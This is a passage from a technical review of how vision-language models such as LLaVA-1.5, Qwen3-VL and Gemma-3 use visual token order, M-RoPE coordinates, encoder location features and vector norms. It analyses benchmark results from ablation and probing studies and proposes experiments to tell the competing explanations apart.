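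The earlier derivation showed that one shared set of coordinates can't remove only the word-to-patch effect, so the researchers used a separate set for each type of attention. Putting all patches at the same distance from a word wouldn't remove the effect either. A patch three rows and four columns from a word and one four rows and three columns away are both at distance 5. But the pairs of numbers assigned to height rotate by three steps for the first patch and four for the second, so the attention scores can still differ.

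They first edited the released Qwen3-VL models without retraining them. Each cell lists scores for the 2, 4 and 8 billion parameter versions. The first column averages ten benchmarks of general understanding and document reading, and the second averages four spatial benchmarks. The last two columns give the percentage of correct boxes on RefCOCO and two related benchmarks, with a lenient and a strict threshold for overlap (IoU).

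| Spatial coordinates kept in | General | Spatial | Boxes, IoU ≥ 0.5 | Boxes, IoU ≥ 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both types of attention | 70.3 / 75.9 / 78.4 | 43.6 / 49.4 / 49.7 | 82.4 / 87.1 / 86.1 | 44.8 / 56.0 / 54.4 |
| Patch to patch only | 70.5 / 76.0 / 78.1 | 43.9 / 49.7 / 50.1 | 82.5 / 87.0 / 86.1 | 45.0 / 55.7 / 54.3 |
| Word to patch only | 63.4 / 68.9 / 74.1 | 42.1 / 47.0 / 48.6 | 18.5 / 16.3 / 5.3 | 1.0 / 0.8 / 0.5 |
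| Neither | 63.4 / 68.6 / 73.7 | 42.3 / 47.2 / 48.4 | 18.7 / 16.4 / 5.3 | 1.0 / 0.7 / 0.5 |

Removing the coordinates from word-to-patch attention changed almost nothing, while removing them from patch-to-patch attention destroyed the models' ability to draw boxes but lowered scores on the spatial benchmarks by only 1 to 2 points. Chien and colleagues found the same contrast between boxes and other questions in LLaVA-1.5. These results also fit those of Cui and colleagues, who found no sign that Qwen models use the backbone's width IDs to tell left from right.

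The collapse may overstate how much information the coordinates provide. Normally, a visual token has zero rotation only relative to itself. With neutral coordinates, it has zero rotation relative to every other patch, a pattern that did not occur in training. The models still kept 90–95% of their general scores, but this unfamiliar pattern may disrupt box drawing more easily than general tasks.

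Training new models without the coordinates gives very different results. Liu and colleagues trained 2- and 4-billion-parameter models with the Qwen3-VL architecture in all four versions, starting from the same weights. The language backbone had no previous training on images. The table gives averages over three random seeds.

| Spatial coordinates kept in | General | Spatial | Boxes, IoU ≥ 0.5 | Boxes, IoU ≥ 0.9 |
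|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both types of attention | 59.2 / 62.0 | 34.9 / 38.0 | 82.5 / 86.4 | 19.3 / 28.0 |
| Patch to patch only | 59.1 / 62.4 | 36.1 / 39.3 | 82.9 / 86.5 | 20.5 / 29.2 |
| Word to patch only | 58.6 / 61.2 | 34.6 / 38.8 | 82.2 / 85.9 | 18.6 / 23.9 |
| Neither | 58.4 / 61.5 | 35.4 / 38.3 | 82.8 / 86.2 | 18.9 / 26.2 |

At the lenient threshold, removing the patch-to-patch coordinates now lowered scores by at most 0.5 points, compared with 64 to 81 points in the released models. A model trained without these coordinates can evidently still find objects, probably by using location information that the encoder left in the tokens, and perhaps with help from the causal mask. The encoder came from the released Qwen3-VL, so its features may have been unusually good for this. The released models had learned to depend on the coordinates, and an inference-time test measures that dependence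 but doesn't show that the task requires them.

Patch-to-patch coordinates still helped with exact boxes. Without them, the larger model lost 4.1 points at the strict threshold, far more than the spread between seeds. The smaller model lost 0.7 points, which could be noise. On the document benchmarks DocVQA and InfoVQA, the losses were between 0.8 and 2.5 points.

Removing the word-to-patch coordinates raised strict box accuracy by 1.2 points in both models. With two other versions of M-RoPE, VideoRoPE and HoPE, the gains were 1.4 to 9.1 points, though from a single seed. Liu and colleagues conclude that these coordinates unhelpfully bias the model toward certain parts of the image. They leave open whether this holds for models trained on far more data.

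Shuffling the coordinates in only one type of attention, as suggested earlier, would help explain the collapse in the released models. Unlike neutral coordinates, shuffled ones give different patches different positions, although some height differences would have an unfamiliar sign. If boxes collapse again when only the patch-to-patch coordinates are shuffled, zero rotation can't be the whole explanation.

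### Layers without position encoding

Some backbones apply RoPE to only some dimensions or layers. In the model from *Intern Lumina U2*, RoPE rotates 64 of the 128 numbers in each query and key, so a position-ID shuffle directly changes only part of every attention score. *VectraYX-Vision-1B* omits RoPE from every fourth layer (5 of 22). A position-ID shuffle has no direct effect in those five layers, but a causal mask on the image would still make token order matter there. A small effect from an ID shuffle is therefore weaker evidence of order invariance in these models than in LLaVA-1.5.

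The study tried to measure the effect of the missing encoding with a simple classifier that predicted which quarter of the picture a visual token came from. Guessing would give 25% accuracy. The classifier's accuracy was 55% at the connector's output, rose to 94% in the middle of the backbone and fell to 88% at the end. It was slightly lower in the five layers without RoPE than the neighbouring layers would suggest. The paper rightly treats this dip as weak evidence, since a layer without position encoding can't add position information from the IDs. All 40 pictures also came from five screen templates, so a token's content, such as part of a title bar, could reveal its location.

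A direct comparison was also inconclusive. A version with RoPE in every layer passed three of nine tests of reading details from screenshots, and the original passed two. But the backbone was trained with RoPE in only some layers, and adding it to the rest raised perplexity on ordinary text by 14%. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the position encoding from the effect of mismatched weights.

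### Attention in both directions

Some backbones let all tokens of an image attend to each other and keep the causal mask for text. The mask M then contains a zero for every pair of visual tokens, so permuting these tokens leaves it unchanged:

PᵀMP = M

The code check described earlier, which moves tokens together with their IDs, therefore works in these models without any change to the mask. An ordinary token shuffle, in which the IDs stay with the slots, isolates the effect of the position encoding. (This doesn't hold if some layers restrict attention to nearby slots.)

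To measure how much the causal mask hurts image representations, Wu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-style models with three different encoders, each with a causal and a bidirectional mask. They then tested how accurately a simple classifier could identify what each patch shows from its vector inside the backbone. With the CLIP encoder, accuracy for the first patch was about 62% under the causal mask and 76% under the bidirectional mask, a gap of 14.35 points. Under the causal mask, the first patch can't attend to any other part of the image. The gap shrank for later patches, and the researchers conclude that even a modest number of visible neighbours provides enough context.

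This suggests that missing context explains little of the damage from a shuffle. A shuffle changes which patches come first, but only the first few slots are badly short of context. If an object covers 20 of 576 patches, the chance that any of them lands in the first five slots is about 16%, and even then most of its other patches would have plenty of context.

With CLIP, question-answering scores also depended little on the mask. The GQA score was 62.6 with the causal mask and 62.7 with the bidirectional mask, and the TextVQA scores were 46.9 and 47.0. Results with the other encoders were mixed. SigLIP gained 3.4 points on TextVQA and lost 4.9 on VizWiz, a set of questions from blind users, while DINOv2, an encoder trained without text, lost 1.6 points on GQA. Wu and colleagues didn't shuffle any tokens.

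### Reversing a second copy of the image

Abhinandan and colleagues link the effect of token order to the attention mask by comparing Qwen3-VL-8B, which uses causal attention within images, with Gemma-3-27B, which uses bidirectional attention within each image. Their prompt contains the image, the question, the image again and the question again. They reversed the patch order and position indices of the second copy of the image, and in another run they shuffled its patches. They expected the reversal to help a causal model slightly, because each patch in the second copy could then attend to different neighbours. They expected it to have no effect on a bidirectional model.

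In both benchmarks below, a group counts as correct only if the model answers all four of its image–question pairs correctly.

| Group accuracy | Second copy in normal order | Reversed | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winoground, Qwen3-VL | 0.403 | 0.410 | 0.403 |
| Winoground, Gemma-3 | 0.318 | 0.298 | 0.312 |
| NaturalBench, Qwen3-VL | 0.374 | 0.374 | 0.380 |
| NaturalBench, Gemma-3 | 0.255 | 0.252 | 0.249 |

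The researchers say the Winoground results confirm their prediction, but the differences are too small to support this. Winoground has 400 groups, so Qwen3-VL's gain is only three groups. Even if the reversal corrected three groups and spoiled none, the exact McNemar test would give a p-value of 0.25. Gemma-3's loss of eight groups would be significant only if no more than 12 groups changed in total, for example ten losses and two gains. On NaturalBench, which has 1,900 groups, the reversal made no difference to Qwen3-VL's score, while the random order raised it by about 11 groups.

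The mask account predicts no effect for Gemma-3, yet its score changed by eight groups, more than Qwen3-VL's gain of three. By the derivation above, Gemma-3's answers should have stayed the same apart from rounding if its patches kept their own position IDs. Either the IDs didn't move with the patches, something else in the model depends on the slots, or noise alone can shift the score by eight groups. In the last case, Qwen3-VL's smaller gain isn't evidence of an effect.

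The benefit of repeating the image also doesn't clearly depend on the attention mask. A second copy should help a causal model more, because patches in the second copy can attend to the whole first copy. Compared with repeating only the question, a second copy of the image raised NaturalBench accuracy by 2.4 points in Qwen3-VL and 0.3 in Gemma-3, as expected, but it raised Winoground accuracy by 2.8 points in Qwen3-VL and 6.5 in Gemma-3.

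The experiment is a weak test of order dependence because the first copy of the image stays in its normal order. Abhinandan and colleagues draw a more cautious and better supported conclusion from the random order, which is that the benefit comes from seeing the image again, whatever the order of the second copy. The two models also differ in size, training data and much else. Wu and colleagues' pairs of models would be far better suited to testing the link because the models in each pair differ only in the mask. An experimenter could shuffle the only copy of the image in both models of a pair and compare the changes.

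### Training a model to recover the order

Training can also change how a model responds to order. *Directed-Tokens* adds a task to LLaVA-1.5's training. It cuts an image into 14-by-14-pixel patches, rearranges them in one of 10,000 fixed ways and gives the model the scrambled image with a description of the original. The model has to identify the rearrangement. It does this with an extra learned token at the end of the input, because the causal mask prevents visual tokens from using a description that comes after them.

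If the 10,000 rearrangements are roughly random, knowing where two particular patches came from is usually enough to identify the right one, because there are far more possible pairs of original locations (331,200) than rearrangements. Solving the puzzle therefore doesn't require reconstructing the whole picture.

The full method, which combines the image puzzle with a word-order puzzle and an extra training objective for attention between image and answer, raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 66.8 to 74.3 on the picture questions of ScienceQA and from 58.2 to 63.2 on TextVQA. The 7.5-point ScienceQA gain is hard to attribute to better use of the image, because replacing the pictures with black ones lowered the original model's score by only 2.7 points. The gain is also not specific to image order, since each part of the method raised the ScienceQA score by a similar amount on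 its own. The image puzzle, used only in the first training stage, raised it to 69.2, the word puzzle to 69.0, and the attention objective to 69.9.

These scores also come from pictures in their normal order, so they don't show how the trained model would respond to a token shuffle. It could become more tolerant because it has seen many scrambled pictures, or more sensitive because the puzzle training rewards it for detecting a wrong arrangement. The version of LLaVA-1.5 in *Random Wins All*, trained with a new token order in every layer, got no such reward, so its tolerance of random order doesn't show which would happen. One test would be to apply the same token shuffle to the trained model and to an ordinary LLaVA-1.5, and compare both the loss in accuracy and the answer-change rate.

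### Choosing a test for each design

| Design | Suitable permutation | Expected effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token per patch, one-dimensional RoPE, causal mask (LLaVA-1.5) | Token shuffle and flips after the connector | Small loss on general questions, large loss on boxes | Shuffles tested; flips untested |
| Merged neighbours (Qwen models) | Shuffle of whole merged tokens, compared with moving 2 by 2 blocks in LLaVA-1.5 | Less damage to details that fit into one token | Untested |
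| Learned queries (Q-Former) | Shuffle of the connector's outputs; flips have no meaning | A loss if the backbone expects certain queries in certain slots | Untested |
| Row separators | Shuffle of the patches with separators fixed | Row boundaries survive, so possibly less disruption than when separators move too | Untested |
| M-RoPE | Separate ID shuffles for patch-to-patch and word-to-patch attention | Large loss on boxes from the first, almost none from the second | Tested with neutral coordinates; shuffles untested |
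| Some layers without position encoding | ID shuffle, then tokens moving with their IDs | A weaker effect of the IDs, while the mask still acts in every layer | Untested |
| Bidirectional attention within the image | Tokens moving with their IDs as a code check, then an ordinary shuffle | None from the first; any effect of the second comes from the IDs | First follows from the mathematics; second untested on a single copy |
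| Image shown twice | The same permutation for both copies | Larger than when one copy stays in order | Only the second copy tested |
| Trained to recover scrambled images | Token shuffle, compared with an ordinary LLaVA-1.5 | Could be smaller or larger | Untested |

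## Why language models tolerate shuffled visual tokens

Three explanations could account for the small losses that Qi and colleagues and others measured on general questions. The encoder may already have stored each patch's location in its token, so the backbone doesn't need the order. The visual vectors may be so large that they overwhelm the position signal, so the backbone can't make much use of the order. Or the questions may depend only on the content of the picture, so the model doesn't need location information from any source. All three explanations predict a small loss on a benchmark like POPE, but they make different predictions for questions that need layout and for tokens that lose their location information. More than one can be true, even within one model.

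### Location inside the tokens

*The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* gives the most direct evidence that visual tokens carry location and that the backbone uses it. The study tests five models on pictures of three coloured squares, shapes or objects in a row or column, with questions such as which colour is to the left of the green square. The researchers trained a linear probe (a simple classifier) on the objects' tokens as they left the connector. After training on 90 pictures, the probe distinguished the left, middle and right objects almost perfectly in 30 new ones. When they applied the same probe to the background, it labelled whole strips of empty patches "left", "middle" or "right", matching the nearest object.

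A probe shows that information is present, but not that the backbone uses it. To test this, the researchers swapped strips of tokens between two pictures, one with red, green and blue squares from left to right and one with the colours reversed. They put the red strip from the right of the reversed picture into the left-hand slots of the original, and the blue strip from the left into the right-hand slots. Every slot held the same colour as before, but the red and blue tokens now came from the opposite side of a picture. When asked what was to the left of green, Qwen2-VL-7B changed its answer from red to blue. It used the location encoded in the tokens rather than the one given by their slots and position IDs.

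Swapping only the squares' own tokens did not reliably have this effect, so location is evidently stored in many copies, and shuffling the tokens preserves all of them.

Two of the five models behaved differently. In Qwen3-VL-8B, exchanging the strips worked only from the backbone's first layer onward, probably because DeepStack supplies encoder features there a second time. In Pixtral-12B, it worked only in layers 8 to 17, which suggests that this backbone computes the order itself. Pixtral was also much worse at the task, scoring 55% on the squares.

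The researchers then removed the encoder's information about order by replacing each object's tokens with those from a picture of the same object alone in the middle, and the background tokens with those from an empty picture. The table gives the percentage accuracy before and after this change. Guessing would get 33.3%.

| Model | Squares | Shapes | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 100 → 60 | 100 → 62 | 100 → 43 |
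| Qwen2-VL-2B | 100 → 62 | 100 → 51 | 96 → 19 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 98 → 57 | 99 → 64 | 99 → 54 |
| Pixtral-12B | 55 → 41 | 55 → 78 | 63 → 42 |

Every model except Pixtral lost a lot of accuracy, but most scores stayed above chance. Qwen2-VL-2B fell below chance on objects, so the edit can also mislead a model. The researchers attribute the remaining accuracy to a backup in the backbone. Once the encoder's information was removed, swapping only the squares' tokens switched Qwen2-VL-7B's answer, but only in layers 11 to 20. The backbone seems to form its own record of the order in those layers, and this record contains almost only relative order, while the encoder's also includes absolute location.

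I would be cautious about the size of this backup because the edit may not remove all location information. An encoder with learned position embeddings marks each patch's position even in a blank image, so the replacement background could still pass those positions to the backbone.

### Changing only the encoder's position code

Cui and colleagues reached a similar conclusion on photographs by mirroring the encoder's column information instead of replacing tokens. After this edit, models from three series answered 84–93% of CV-Bench's left–right questions as they did when the photograph itself was mirrored. Without the edit, they matched those answers on only 6–46% of questions. Mirroring the backbone's position IDs changed very few answers.

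Part of the encoder effect comes from disruption, since random permutations of the columns also changed many answers even when they kept the two objects in order. But permutations that reversed the objects changed answers 19 to 31 percentage points more often than those that kept their order, so the answers depend to some extent on the encoder's code.

The same encoder edit also affected how models drew boxes and read printed words. When a description named an object on the left or right and a similar object stood on the other side, both Qwen2.5-VL models drew the box they would draw for the mirrored picture in about 57% of cases, against 4–6% without the edit. Mirroring the backbone's IDs left that share unchanged, though that edit barely alters the rotations in these models. The encoder edit reduced accuracy on single printed words to zero, and about a third of the wrong readings began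 with the first letters of the word spelled backwards, so even letter order can come from the encoder.

### Can a stronger location signal repair errors?

If the encoder supplies most of the location information, strengthening that information should correct some mistakes. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* tests this on natural photographs by adding the probe's directions, scaled by a factor α, to every visual token. This corrected 40.2% of Gemma-3-4B's failures and 54.5% of Qwen2-VL-2B's, compared with 9.6% and 13.1% for random directions.

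These figures are upper limits, because the researchers picked the best α for each question after seeing the result. With one α for all questions, the method corrected 26.8% and 42.6%. It also made some correct answers wrong. On all 440 questions with α = 6, Qwen2-VL-2B improved from 60.0% to 70.9%, but Gemma-3-4B only from 52.7% to 53.6%.

The mechanism isn't clear either. As described, the edit adds the same vector to every token, which doesn't obviously make left more distinct from right. The contrast with random directions shows that the probe found directions that affect the answer, but I don't think it shows much more.

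### How encoders represent rows and columns

An encoder can write location into its tokens in two ways. One is to add a learned position embedding to each patch at the start, as in LLaVA-1.5. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (Mannes, Maturi and colleagues, 2026) analyzed four image classifiers of this type with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a vector into many simpler features. About 20 of 3,840 features responded to particular rows or columns, and in the main model almost all of them covered a band one or two patches wide. Together they formed something close to a coordinate system. Removing the row features damaged the row information but left the column information mostly intact, and vice versa.

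The other way is to rotate queries and keys inside the encoder, as the Qwen models do. Nothing is added to the patch vectors, so location has to enter them through attention. Li and colleagues show how in *Reading Images Like Texts*. Take one pair of numbers that turns by θ per column, with query (q₀, q₁) for object A and key (k₀, k₁) for object B, m columns apart. The attention score from A to B is

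(q₀k₀ + q₁k₁) cos mθ ± (q₀k₁ − q₁k₀) sin mθ

with a plus if A is to the right of B and a minus if it is to the left. The score determines how much of B's content A takes in, so A's vector ends up different on the two sides. Rows use other pairs of numbers, which keeps the two directions apart.

In a test on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, replacing one object's tokens with the other's lowered the average probability of the right answer only from 0.909 to 0.858. Li and colleagues conclude that a single object's tokens contain enough information to determine the relation. Given the strips described above, the background could also have supplied that information, but under either explanation the tokens themselves encode location.

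The two designs also differ in when location appears. In Gemma-3-4B's encoder, which uses learned embeddings, the strips were present before the first attention layer. In Qwen2-VL-7B's encoder, which uses rotations, they formed over the first five to ten layers. When Mannes and colleagues switched off the rotations in the first six of an encoder's twelve layers, the later layers restored 50–71% of the spatial structure. Removing location from such an encoder therefore requires switching off the rotations in every layer.

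### Do large visual vectors drown out position?

Qi and colleagues attribute the tolerance to the size of the visual vectors. They measured the length, or norm, of the vectors entering LLaVA-1.5's backbone for 5,000 pairs of images and texts. Visual tokens had norms of roughly 10 to 1,000, and text tokens roughly 0.3 to 1. *LatentLens* (2026) also finds larger norms for visual tokens in all nine combinations of encoder and language model it examines, often by a factor of 10 to 100.

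Their argument starts from the attention score between a word's query q and a visual token's key k. With φ for the angle between the two after RoPE has rotated them, and d for the number of dimensions,

s = ‖q‖ ‖k‖ cos φ / √d

If visual vectors are M times as long as text vectors, Qi and colleagues assume that their keys are M times as long too. The scores for visual tokens would then be M times as large and the image would take nearly all the attention. To go on writing sensible text, the model must learn to push these scores down, which leaves each visual token with a small attention weight a. The softmax function gives the effect of a small change in angle on that weight:

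∂a/∂φ = a (∂s/∂φ − Σ aₖ ∂sₖ/∂φ)

where the sum runs over all tokens that the word can attend to. A small a makes the whole expression small, so Qi and colleagues conclude that the position signal has little influence.

This last step doesn't single out position. A small attention weight reduces the influence of a token's content just as much, and the content clearly gets through. What matters for telling patches apart is the ratio of their weights, which depends only on the difference between their scores:

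a₁ / a₂ = exp(s₁ − s₂)

If the model lowers all visual scores by the same amount, the ratio between two patches' attention weights doesn't change, and RoPE can still favour one patch over the other. If the model divides all the scores by M, the factor by which they were enlarged, it only cancels the enlargement. It is also misleading to say that visual vectors overwhelm position embeddings in LLaVA-1.5's backbone, because RoPE doesn't add a position vector to them.

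### The normalisation objection

The assumption that longer vectors produce longer keys is a bigger problem. LLaVA-1.5's backbone comes from the LLaMA family, which normalises every vector before computing queries, keys and values. It uses RMSNorm, which divides a vector x of D numbers by their typical size and multiplies the result by learned gains g:

RMSNorm(x) = g ⊙ x / √(‖x‖²/D + ε)

Making x longer increases the denominator by the same factor, apart from the effect of the tiny constant ε. *The Unseen Bias* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2025) reports average norms of 39.96 for LLaVA-1.5's visual tokens and 1.08 for its text tokens. With the 7B model's values of D = 4,096 and ε = 10⁻⁵, the normalised lengths are 64.0 and 62.9 before the gains are applied, so normalisation reduces a 37-fold difference to less than 2%.

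*The Gate Always Closes* (2026) raises the same objection in another setting. Extra tokens with 36 times the norm of text tokens disrupted a frozen model's output, but the paper rules out inflated attention scores as the cause because LLaMA normalises tokens before computing attention.

In the visual token with the largest norm in each model, *LatentLens* finds larger values across all dimensions. RMSNorm removes this kind of difference by dividing the vector by its overall size. The objection would be weaker if a few extreme values produced the large norms, because the division would then shrink all the other values.

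There seems to be no published reply that defends the original assumption. Li, Xue and colleagues do offer another way for large norms to matter. Each layer of the backbone adds an update to the unnormalised vector:

h(next) = h + F(Norm(h))

The update F has about the same size for every token, so it turns a long vector less than a short one. An update of length 1 at a right angle to the vector would turn a text vector of length 1.08 by about 43 degrees and a visual vector of length 39.96 by about 1.4 degrees. Li, Xue and colleagues call this "representational inertia". In the models they examined, visual tokens did change direction less from layer to layer than text tokens, and the difference was smaller in models with a smaller norm gap.

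Inertia could plausibly make a backbone less sensitive to order. The causal mask affects a visual token only by changing what it takes in from other tokens. If these updates barely change the direction of the token's vector, later layers receive nearly the same vector in any order. But position IDs still affect how the question's words attend to patches, because RoPE rotates the normalised keys at full strength despite the inertia. The earlier results on boxes are also hard to reconcile with any strong version of the norm account. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on RefCOCO collapsed when its position IDs were wrong, so the backbone was using them despite the 37-fold gap.

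### What the remedies show

Qi and colleagues retrained LLaVA-1.5 with visual vectors scaled down to the size of text vectors. A second version also received features from the encoder's intermediate layers. The synthetic 2DS set has 3,000 questions, half about absolute and half about relative position.

| Accuracy (%) | LLaVA-1.5 | Normalised | Normalised, with intermediate features |
|---|---|---|---|
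| 2DS, all questions | 56.63 | 59.30 | 64.80 |
| 2DS, absolute position | 76.3 | 79.6 | 83.4 |
| 2DS, relative position | 36.9 | 39.0 | 46.2 |
| CV-Bench 2D | 56.59 | 59.91 | 58.69 |
| GQA | 61.46 | 62.04 | 62.52 |
| VQAv2 | 78.20 | 78.76 | 79.17 |
| POPE | 87.30 | 87.30 | 87.70 |

Normalisation raised the 2DS score by 2.67 points, and 86% of that gain came from questions that identify objects by colour alone. Accuracy on relations between shapes fell by 1.6 points. The study reports no repeated training runs, so some of these differences may be chance.

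Even a reliable gain wouldn't show that the backbone had started to use token order, because matching the norms may simply make training go better. Li, Xue and colleagues also retrained LLaVA-1.5 with a normalisation layer after the connector, and report better results on MMLU, a test without any images. Shuffling the normalised model's visual tokens would be more informative. If large norms had kept the backbone from using token order, shuffling should now lower performance more than it did before normalisation. Qi and colleagues don't report this test in the 2025 version of their study.

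The intermediate features added another 5.5 points on 2DS, twice the gain from normalisation. Because these features come from the encoder, the improvement fits the view that location information inside the tokens matters most. Attention in this version also concentrated on fewer patches. Qi and colleagues partly agree with this view, suggesting that better location information from the encoder reduces the backbone's need for position encoding.

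### When content is enough

The simplest explanation is that many questions don't need layout. It accounts well for the results on POPE, where a random quarter of the tokens was nearly enough.

A question can also depend on layout in the picture but not in the backbone, because the encoder can use that layout before the tokens are shuffled. Recognising a face depends on how the eyes and mouth are arranged, but once the encoder has combined them, a single token may indicate "face" in any position. Mannes and colleagues' experiments with classifiers show how much recognition can depend on layout inside an encoder. When they moved the position features to the wrong patches without changing the image, accuracy at naming the main object fell by 24 to 31 points more than when they exchanged the same features between images.

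But this explanation can't cover left–right questions, which need layout and which newer models mostly answer correctly even when the token order is mirrored.

### Rival predictions

The table treats each explanation as if it alone were true. A "layout question" is one that can't be answered from a list of the objects in the picture.

| Test | Tokens contain location | Large vectors hide position | Content is enough | Result so far |
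|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle, content question | Little loss | Little loss | Little loss | Little loss |
| Shuffle, layout question | Little loss | Little loss, but poor accuracy from the start | Large loss | Large loss for LLaVA-1.5 on 2DS; newer models tested mainly with mirrored order, which changed few left–right answers |
| Encoder's location removed, order intact, layout question | Large loss | Little loss, accuracy already poor | Little loss, because order still gives the layout | Large loss in Qwen, Gemma and InternVL3 models |
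| Encoder's location removed and tokens shuffled, layout question | Chance level | No further loss | Chance level | Untested |
| Visual vectors scaled down, then shuffled, layout question | No extra loss | Larger loss than before scaling | No extra loss | Untested |

The evidence suggests that newer models can answer left–right questions after shuffling because the tokens themselves contain location information. For most general benchmarks, it suggests that the content of the tokens is enough to answer the questions. The evidence is less clear for LLaVA-1.5. Its drop on 2DS and its dependence on position IDs for boxes suggest that its tokens don't contain all the location information it needs.

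### An experiment to decide between them

The deciding experiment compares accuracy with the tokens in order and shuffled, each with and without the encoder's location signal. The three-square pictures suit this test because several models score near 100% on them before shuffling, while guessing gives 33%. For Qwen2-VL-7B, two of the four results already exist.

| | Original order | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
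| Encoder's location intact | 100% | ? |
| Encoder's location removed | 60% | ? |

If accuracy stays near 100% after a shuffle that leaves the tokens' location information intact, the tokens alone are enough. If it falls to 33%, the backbone depends on token order even when the tokens contain location information. The lower right cell shows where the remaining 60% comes from. A fall to 33% there would mean the backbone had used the order as a backup, while a result near 60% would mean the edit had left some location information in the tokens.

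The shuffle test should also include a horizontal flip of the token grid, which can show whether the model swaps left and right or is just confused. Once the encoder's location information is removed, the tokens no longer conflict with their positions in the sequence, so a backbone that uses token order as a backup should pick the square on the opposite side.

The hard part is removing location without damaging anything else. Switching off the encoder's position code also harms recognition, as the classifiers showed. Replacing tokens, as in the three-square study, avoids this but may leave coordinates in the background. For a model with a fixed grid such as LLaVA-1.5, there is a gentler option. Average the visual tokens at each grid place i over several thousand varied pictures to get μᵢ, average these over all places to get μ, and edit each token vᵢ as follows:

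vᵢ′ = vᵢ − μᵢ + μ

This removes what each position has in common across images and keeps what is specific to each image. It does not remove information about relative location, which depends on the objects.

With any method, a new probe trained on the edited tokens should fail to predict their original positions. This check matters because location is hard to erase completely. After Mannes and colleagues removed the position features from their main model, a probe still identified a patch's exact place 22.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% by chance. The model should still be able to name the colours in the picture. If it can't, the edit has destroyed content along with location.

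The next step should be to repeat the same four runs on photographs with left–right questions, on RefCOCO boxes and on short random strings of digits. The answer may well differ across these tasks. For example, coarse location information in the tokens might be enough to tell left from right, while predicting an exact box still requires the position IDs.

An experimenter can test the norm account without retraining by multiplying all visual vectors by a constant, from 1 down to about 1/37 in LLaVA-1.5, and measuring how much shuffling hurts performance at each setting. Because of RMSNorm, the first layer's queries and keys stay almost the same, so the scaling mainly changes how far each update turns the visual tokens. If inertia explains the tolerance, shuffling should hurt more as the vectors shrink. The model is not used to smaller vectors, so each setting needs its own baseline run with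 the tokens in their original order. Shuffling the tokens in a model trained with normalised vectors would avoid that problem but would require a full training run.
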